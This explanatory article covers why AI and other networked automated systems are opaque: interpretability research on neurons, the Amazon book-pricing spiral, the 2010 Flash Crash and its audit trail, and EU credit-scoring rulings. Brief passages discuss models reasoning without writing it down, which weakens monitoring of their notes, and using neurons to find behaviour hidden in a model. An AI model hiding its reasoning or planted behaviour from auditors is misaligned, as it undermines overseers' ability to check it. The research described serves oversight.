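# Opacity in Networked AI Systems and the Use of Other Systems to Explain Them

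## Why AI systems are opaque, and why networks of them are more so

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it produced a given result. That person may be a customer, a regulator or the engineer who built the system. Builders of modern AI can usually measure how often a system gets the right answer, but often cannot say why it gave a particular one. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

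Connecting AI systems makes them harder to understand. A networked system consists of two or more automated systems whose outputs become each other's inputs, whether or not anyone designed them as a whole. Examples include pricing programs that track one another's prices and teams of AI models that pass work along. To understand such a system, people often add another system that records, translates, summarises or explains what happens. The added system is the auxiliary system, and the system people want to understand is the primary system.

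### Opaque to whom

Suppose a hospital buys a program that marks suspicious patches on X-rays. The vendor keeps the code secret, and most of the doctors could not read it anyway. Even the vendor's engineers, who can read the code, may not know why the program marked a particular patch. The sociologist Jenna Burrell set out these three sources of opacity in 2016: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machines optimise over very many variables at once and how people reason. A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for missing skill, but neither removes the mismatch.

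Calling a system "opaque" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes this point from Burrell and extends it. Wood and Rebera argue that some systems are understandable in principle but opaque in practice. Even a competent engineer may be unable to understand such a system because it has too many connections to examine, or because the developer retrains it before the examination is over. Other systems are opaque in principle, so that no user or developer is in a position to understand them. Wood and Rebera list several possible causes, including mathematics that nobody has worked out yet, layers of a model whose meaning people cannot identify, and programs that rewrite themselves while running. They think that virtually every system trained on large amounts of data is opaque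 in both ways. The claim about opacity in practice is fairly safe, but the claim about opacity in principle is bolder because it rests partly on a prediction about what better tools will be able to show.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity means that people do not know which patterns in the world a trained model relies on when it gives an output. Learning opacity means that they do not understand how training made the model what it is. An engineer could in theory solve one without solving the other, much as a mechanic may know how an engine runs without knowing how the factory made it.

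### Reading every number without finding a reason

Most AI models today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function that often works like a threshold. The output goes to neurons in the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and the developer has a stored copy of all of them.

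A very small network is perfectly readable. Take one with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. It needs two neurons:

- Neuron A adds the two inputs.
- Neuron B adds the two inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 if the total is negative.
- The network's output is A minus twice B.

If the inputs are 1 and 0, A gives 1 and B gives 0, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, A gives 2 and B gives 1, so the output is 0. Anyone who works through the cases can see that B comes on only when both inputs are on, and that it then cancels A. But a reader can interpret the weight of −2 as "cancel" only if they already know what B detects.

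Although a large language model has billions of parameters, its developer could print out every multiplication that led from a question to a word of the answer. The printout would be complete and correct, but nobody could use it as an explanation. A person who asks for a reason wants something like "the model took the patient's age into account", and no line of the printout has that form. To give such a reason, the developer must find out what each neuron's output stands for. That depends on the neurons that feed it and on how later neurons use its output, so the developer must interpret those neurons too.

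Size alone can make a system opaque. A person can easily read a flowchart of five yes-or-no questions but not one of a million, even if each question is simple. Neural networks are also hard to read because nothing in them has a label. Even a neuron's position within its layer is uninformative, because ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders and the network will compute exactly the same thing as long as their connections move with them.

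The weights have no labels because nobody chose their values. Training starts with random weights. It measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers (the loss), then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats these two steps many times, and neither step requires a weight to mean anything to a person.

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three features of training, which they borrow from the study of complex systems in nature. Small differences in the random starting weights can grow into large ones. Training also contains feedback, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Finally, the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Engineers can record every weight at every step and still be surprised. In "grokking", for example, a network first fits its training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, begins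 to do well on new ones.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would change how such systems learn. They argue by analogy, and their argument is probably stronger against some kinds of understanding than others. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a given day next year, but they know a good deal about how storms form. Similarly, someone might understand grokking without being able to predict an individual weight.

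### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

In the autumn of 2026, people argued publicly about how far prediction opacity is permanent. They disagreed on the basic question of whether a single neuron inside a network has a function that a person can name.

For several years most researchers thought that a network could not be understood by reading its neurons directly. Their best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to store than neurons will use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, reading the network directly is pointless, and researchers must first train a second model that approximates the first but separates its concepts, then study the second model.

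In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata's own earlier work, had misread the evidence. Cammarata blamed InceptionV1's messy late layers on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each side is called a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By comparison, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

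Cammarata hedges the 90% figure heavily. It comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on the threshold for counting weak responses and on what counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the ship Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, which could be counted as one thing or two.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic work in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion from Goodfire. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in one model at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) write a short description of what a neuron does. Given this description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy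 contrast. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One example shows why earlier researchers may have seen so much confusion. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated kinds of text, those about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and those about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

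Other researchers were less impressed. According to Newsroom America's summary of the reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also thought the claim stretches "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata conceded that the work was not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

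The measurements are least encouraging for combinations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep, for each piece of a text, to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. As models get bigger, the share they must keep falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rises, from about 14,000 neurons in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group also found that Goodfire had omitted one always-active block of neurons from its count, and that including it raises the share kept in Goodfire's own model from about 8% to about 18%.

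Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A reader can know 90% of the words in a book and still be unable to follow its argument. The November results make it likely that the individual parts of a network are far more readable than researchers believed in 2023. They do not yet explain why a model gives a particular answer, which in a large model would mean tracing how some hundreds of thousands of labelled parts act on one another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons picked to detect harmful text beat keyword search but usually do less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. It also reports that neurons help auditors find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model.

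### What a network adds

Everything so far concerns one model with one owner. Connecting systems adds difficulties that would exist even if each system were as readable as the two-neuron example above.

Feedback is the most familiar reason that networks of AI systems are more opaque than single systems. When system A's output affects system B, and B's output affects A, studying either one alone does not explain its behaviour. Stein and Raidl note that in complex systems a pattern can arise from interactions among the parts, without central control. An investigator who takes such a system apart to inspect the pieces stops those interactions and loses the pattern that needed explaining.

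The order of events also matters. Suppose two programs each add $10 to a shared account holding $100. Each program reads the balance, then writes back that balance plus $10. These four steps can interleave in six ways. In two of them, one program finishes before the other starts, and the account ends at $120. In the other four, both programs read $100 before either writes, so the account ends at $110, which is $10 too little even though both programs are correct.

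The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of steps. For two programs of ten steps each, choosing an order means choosing which 10 of the 20 time slots belong to the first program, and there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways to do this.

| Programs of ten steps each | Possible orderings | Time to test all, at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184,756 | under a fifth of a second |
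| 3 | about 5.6 trillion | about 64 days |
| 4 | about 4.7 billion trillion | about 150 million years |

Most of these orderings make no difference, because steps that use nothing in common can be swapped without changing the result. But the investigator rarely knows beforehand which orderings matter. The investigator can settle the question with a record of the order that actually occurred, such as a trace, which links the steps that different components took in response to one request.

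Often nobody holds that record. The parts of a networked system may belong to different companies, each of which logs only its own side. Their clocks may not be synchronized, and their lawyers may advise against sharing the logs. The secrecy Burrell describes therefore also occurs within the system, between its owners. If nobody designed the whole system, nobody has a duty to explain it. Even if each owner gives a true and complete account of its own part, the combined accounts may still leave out why an event happened.

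### Two booksellers on Amazon

Nearly all of this appears in a case from April 2011 that involved no AI. A researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work on the genetics of development that was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, according to a blog post by Eisen excerpted in Using Data's *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*. Eisen at first thought the price was a joke.

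Amazon lets outside sellers set prices with programs that take rivals' prices into account, as The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained. Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies from 8 to 18 April and worked out the rule each seller's program followed. The seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook, which set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports both rules from Eisen's analysis, and Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes him on the larger ratio.

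Each rule is one line long and makes some commercial sense. Undercutting a rival slightly wins the sale. Charging 27% more is odder, and Eisen's guess was that bordeebook did not own a copy and would have had to buy profnath's to fill an order. Together, though, the rules multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

After *n* rounds, a starting price *P* becomes *P* × 1.268ⁿ, so $100 passes $23 million in about 52 rounds. The growth comes from the combination of the two rules. With profnath's rule fixed, prices rise without limit if bordeebook's multiplier is above about 1.0017 and drift down if it is below, so whether profnath's program was harmless depended on a number in bordeebook's.

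The published prices are consistent with Eisen's account. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that the two new copies were priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first saw them. The second price is 1.270589 times the first. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93, on 18 April according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), and stopped rising when profnath noticed. If the price was multiplied by 1.268 each round, it would take almost exactly ten rounds to rise from $2,198,177.95 to the peak, which fits one round a day over the ten days that Eisen watched.

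A shopper who saw the price once could not have explained it. Each seller knew its own pricing rule and could have worked out the other's by watching, but evidently neither did. Amazon displayed both prices but had no particular reason to investigate them. A biologist with no part in the sales found the explanation by writing down the prices for ten days. Feedback between programs has had far more serious results, as among the trading programs in the 2010 stock market crash, which one person recording prices by hand could not have explained.

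### Auxiliary systems, and what to ask of them

Eisen did by hand what an auxiliary system does. For systems that run faster, or produce more than a person can read, it is natural to have a machine do this work. The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen fears a "dystopia of future science" in which computers find solutions that physicists cannot follow. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn proposes more tools, possibly AI-based themselves, to break such solutions into manageable chunks.

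A method that takes less effort is to read what the primary system writes about its own reasoning, since many language models produce working notes before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers worry about relying on these notes, because more of a model's thinking may now happen internally without being written down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for that reason, the team has moved from trying to fully decompose a network towards building tools that directly inspect a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers a network holds at each layer while it processes a piece of input.

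An auxiliary system of any kind can give an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the result. In the Amazon case, it was plausible that collectors had bid up the price of a rare book, or, as Eisen first thought, that a graduate student was playing a prank. Either explanation would have satisfied someone who saw the price on a single day, but only the explanation based on two pricing rules also correctly predicts the next day's price.

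Plausibility can be especially misleading when the auxiliary system is a language model, because language models produce fluent explanations whether or not they have identified the cause. Researchers therefore need to test an explanation by something other than its persuasiveness. They can use it to predict something new, as Tigges and colleagues did with their descriptions of neurons. They can interfere with the primary system, as Shone and Dunlap did by switching neurons off, and see whether the result changes as the explanation implies. Or they can compare the explanation with an independently kept record.

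Checking an explanation depends as much on access as on skill. The people best placed to do it are often those who own the primary system, or who built the auxiliary one and would like it to work. Outsiders may have neither the records nor permission to intervene in the systems. Even a willing and independent checker can be left unsure. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study concepts taken from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing program, by solving puzzles. Their results improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves. Although they were among the best judges of chess alive, it was difficult to establish how completely they had grasped those ideas.

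## The 2010 Flash Crash and the market-wide record built after it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within about half an hour. Nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025), written for the advocacy group Better Markets. Traders could see prices falling, but neither they nor the regulators could explain why. Much of the trading came from programs that reacted to one another's orders, which made the market a networked system.

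Two US regulators investigated the Flash Crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their staffs' preliminary findings to 18 May and their final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

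The final staff report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, starts at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Selling them makes money when the index falls, so the company could use them to offset possible losses on shares it owned. The staff report does not name the company, but Daly identifies it in *The Telltale Trade* as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. Daly also notes that fears about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market.

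The company sold through a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Traders often tie sales to volume to keep a large order from overwhelming the market, because the program sells more only when others are trading more. Earlier that year, the company had made a sale of similar size using methods that also factored in price and time. According to the staff report, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in the earlier sale and about 20 minutes on 6 May.

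The first buyers included high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares, or units of SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500's shares. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

High-frequency firms rarely hold what they buy for long, and they soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. According to the staff report, they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of all trading in the E-mini, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

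At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied at once and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling because there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop.

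### How selling sped up the selling

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) picks out the feedback in this account: the first sales raised trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. A toy model shows when such feedback runs away. The model ignores prices and assumes that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the same minute, counting the program's own sale. Suppose that other traders also exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for unrelated reasons. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, then in the next minute it sells

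0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × *S*) = 900 + 0.09*k* × *S*.

If *k* is below about 11.1, 0.09*k* is less than 1, so each minute's increase in sales is smaller than the one before, and sales level off at 900/(1 − 0.09*k*). Above that threshold, each increase is larger than the one before, and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

| Times each contract trades (*k*) | 0.09*k* | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 10 | Level at which sales settle |
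|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 900 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 900 | 1,636 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 900 | 5,862 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 900 | 13,038 | none |

Feedback can do a lot of damage even below the threshold. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 cuts the time the program needs to sell 75,000 contracts from 76 minutes to 16.

Nobody wrote this behaviour into any program. The seller's program set the 9%, but *k* depended on how many other firms were trading and how much each was willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They could not have absorbed the roughly 35,000 contracts the program sold by 2:45, so they had to resell most of what they bought. An engineer who tested the seller's program alone, in a market whose volume did not respond to it, would have found nothing wrong.

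The value of *k* on 6 May is hard to measure. Because the program aimed at 9% of recent volume, total volume would have been about 11 times its sales even if it had caused none of the other trading. To find *k*, an investigator would need to know which trades would not have happened without the sale.

### Why minutes took months to reconstruct

The futures trading was the easier part to reconstruct because all E-mini trades took place on one exchange. This gave the CFTC a record of every trade, with the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. A sequence number put trades within the same second in order. With this record, Kirilenko and colleagues could sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

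Shares traded both on and off many exchanges. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, kept separate audit trails. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), a proposal published a month after the crash, says these trails recorded different information in different formats, which made it hard to view trading across several markets. Thomases adds in *A Step in the Right Direction* that investigators found some of the data inaccurate or inaccessible.

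Differences between exchanges' clocks also made it hard to establish the order of events. Suppose one exchange records a sale at 2:45:28.1 and another records a fall in price at 2:45:28.3. If their clocks may differ by half a second, an investigator cannot tell which came first, and so cannot rule out that the price fall caused the sale.

The trails also had no common identifier for customers. A fund that sold through three brokers could appear as three unrelated sellers, and an investigator who wanted its total sales had to ask each broker who its customers were. A-Team Insight's *CFTC's Gensler Elaborates on Why Identification Standards are so Important* recounts how Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, described such identification problems to a Senate committee.

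### What caused the fall

The regulators blamed a large automated sale, made without regard to price at a time when traders were nervous and few were willing to hold what they bought. The CME immediately objected, maintaining that its markets had "functioned properly" and that the sale was genuine hedging (CME Group, 2010). It also argued that the sale was small, since 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

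Neither percentage is good evidence that the sale was harmless. The first compares a 20-minute sale with a whole day's trading. The second follows almost automatically from the program's rule, because selling 9% of the previous minute's volume amounts to less than 9% of the current minute's whenever volume is rising. Volume is also the wrong measure, because firms can raise it by passing contracts back and forth without being any more willing to hold them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell.

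The timing of the recovery is stronger support for the CME's case. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, so it sold more than half of its total afterwards, while prices were mostly rising. Selling at that pace was evidently not enough to cause a crash once buyers had returned.

Many people suspected high-frequency trading firms of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how the firms' holdings moved with prices, second by second, in the three days before the crash and during it. The relationship did not change when prices collapsed, although it did for slower market makers. This does not show that the high-frequency firms were harmless, because they normally bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, which may do little harm on a calm day but a good deal on a bad one. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as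 prices fell further. The researchers also make no causal claims about these patterns, since prices and holdings affect each other.

The study also does not independently confirm the regulators' account. The staff report drew partly on an early version of the study, and the study's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked instead at the connection between markets. Normally, when E-minis become cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, so buyers in the stock market indirectly help absorb sales of futures. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash. If so, the seller had to find buyers in the futures market alone, and the same sale might have done much less harm on a day when the link was working.

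Menkveld and Yueshen also had the seller's own trades, which helped with a narrower dispute about how its program sold. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that the program never sold by accepting buyers' prices. If so, the program waited for buyers to accept its prices and could hardly have pushed the market down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which take the best price available. Outsiders could not easily have checked Nanex's argument because the public data feed does not identify traders.

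In April 2015, US prosecutors named a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, and charged him with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel before anyone accepts them, to make others believe that many people want to sell. They alleged that on 6 May 2010 Sarao's false orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

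Sarao may have made the market more fragile, but he probably did not cause the crash alone. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched his program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His case also exposes a gap in the evidence, because Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades, and a successful spoofing order never becomes a trade.

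### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC responded to the missing data by ordering an auxiliary system on the scale of the whole stock market. Rule 613, adopted in July 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It was to follow orders from the moment customers placed them, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). Domina and Samardzija, in *SEC Adopts Rule to Require Consolidated Audit Trail for Markets*, describe its scope as every order, cancellation and trade in exchange-listed shares and options across the US, which includes the cancelled orders that trade records leave out.

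Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 1,000 shares. The CAT builds the history of that order in five steps:

1. The broker reports the new order, with its time, size and terms, an order number and a code for the customer.
2. The broker sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another. It reports each transfer with a new number, which travels with the order.
3. Each exchange reports that it has received an order, and gives the number that came with it.
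4. Each exchange reports what happened next, such as a trade, a change or a cancellation.
5. The central database matches the numbers from senders and receivers, joins the reports into one chain and gives the chain its own identifier.

An investigator can start from either sale and work back to the fund, or start from the fund's code and find its other orders, including those placed through other brokers. The linked records closely resemble a trace in a software system. They depend on every participant's report, since one missing or mistyped number breaks the link between records.

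Brokers have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so the CAT can help people explain a crash afterwards but not stop one in progress. The SEC also had to address clock synchronisation, and WatersTechnology's *SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail* warned that the proposal's short passage on it could doom the entire project. The final plan allows exchanges' clocks an error of up to 100 microseconds and brokers' clocks up to 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' records can disagree by a tenth of a second. High-frequency programs can act many times in that interval. Matching numbers help establish the sequence of events, because an exchange cannot receive an order before the broker sends it. If no message connects two brokers' orders, it may be impossible to tell from the record which came first.

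The market-wide record still lacks some links between orders and customers. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one "representative" order before sending it to the market. In January 2026 the SEC gave firms until 31 January 2028 to meet certain requirements to link these orders to the customers behind them, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026).

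The CAT's largest omission is futures, even though the sale at the centre of the regulators' account of the crash was a sale of futures. The CAT covers only shares and options, as Joseph Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told a House subcommittee in a hearing summarised by Delta Strategy Group (2017). If the same events happened again, the CAT would show in detail how the selling spread through the stock market, but investigators would still have to combine its data with the futures exchange's separate records to see where the selling began.

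### Cost, privacy and the courts

Building the CAT has cost over $500 million, and its original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. Brokers and exchanges have fought for years over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court rejected the plan on 25 July 2025 as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the database intact.

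The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*, 2026). The new arrangement lasts two years and splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The dispute continues, and the trading firm Citadel Securities is seeking the return of $119 million in earlier fees (Law360, *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC*, 2026). By May, Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association were again challenging an SEC order in the appeals court, with support from the industry group SIFMA (SIFMA, *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

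Critics also object to the surveillance itself. The CAT is useful because it gives each customer a code that connects all of their orders, but this code also lets the government follow the trading of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. A single store of such data would also be valuable to thieves. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to submit most individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators can still follow one person's orders, but must ask a broker who that person is. In April 2026 the SEC opened a broader review and asked for views on how to balance regulatory need against privacy and civil liberties, according to Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

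In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and to have Congress pay for it. Firms would still report much the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. SIFMA supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The proposal would repeal Rule 613, Newsroom America reports. For now, the rule remains in force and the CAT runs on its interim funding.

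### Reasons that no record of orders contains

Even a CAT with futures, perfect clocks and no missing links would record only what firms sent to the market. During the crash, many firms stopped offering to buy. A complete record would show when each firm's orders stopped, but not why. A program reaching a loss limit, a fault in a data feed and a trader pressing a button would all leave the same gap. The regulators' staff had to interview firms to learn that many automated systems had paused because prices were moving so sharply. If a firm traded with a large neural network, its own engineers might be unable to explain why it stopped.

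An investigator can sometimes infer a program's rule from its behaviour, as Michael Eisen did with two booksellers' prices on Amazon. Someone with a complete record of 6 May could work out the seller's target of roughly 9% by comparing its trades with the previous minute's volume. Showing that the program ignored price would be harder, because a program instructed to stop at a price below any the market reached would have left the same record.

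For the same reason, more data would not fully settle what caused the crash. The large sale, the false orders, the high-frequency trading and the broken link between markets may all have contributed. To find out which were necessary, investigators would have to rerun the afternoon without each one in turn. They can attempt this in simulations, but they have to assume how every other program would have responded, because those programs belong to the firms.

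Records of orders are also weak evidence of intent. High-frequency firms legitimately cancel most of the orders they place, so cancellations alone do not prove spoofing. The prosecutors' case against Sarao relied partly on his emails to software developers, in which he asked for a function to cancel an order if the market price came close to it.

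## Credit scores passed between companies, and the duty to explain them

Investigators of the 2010 crash had to assemble a record that nobody held, whereas in consumer credit a record usually exists but the person concerned cannot see it. A scoring company calculates how likely someone is to pay and sends the result to banks, phone companies and other businesses, which use it to decide whether to accept that person as a customer. The main difficulty is that a business that turns a customer down does not know the reasons for the score, while the scoring company, which does, can reply that it turned nobody down. Feedback is a lesser problem because scores flow mostly in one direction.

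The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on this arrangement in 2023 and 2025.

### A loan refusal in Germany

SCHUFA, a German company, scores consumers by placing each person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it a negative report on her. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

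That last point mattered under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA did not owe OQ this information, and the bank generally would not have it. The administrative court in Wiesbaden that heard OQ's appeal saw this gap and asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself counted as a decision.

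On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the scoring company, which has the information, but the duty still depends on how much the bank relies on the score. If a bank gave real weight to other evidence, the scoring company could argue that its score was not decisive, and an applicant would find it hard to prove otherwise.

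The ruling also cast doubt on whether the scores were legal. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, if the law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law contained a valid authorisation, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide that question.

### A €10 phone contract in Austria

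In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming a trade secret.

A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. She challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court.

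That court asked an expert what CK needed to know. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. She had good reason to check, because the score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

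| | OQ's case | CK's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer had | Her score and an outline of the method | A favourable score and a statement about equal weighting |
| What the business that refused her had | A negative report, but generally not the reasoning behind it | An assessment that she was not creditworthy |
| What the scoring company had | The elements of the score and their weights | The data, the formula and the assessment actually used |

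### What the customer may learn

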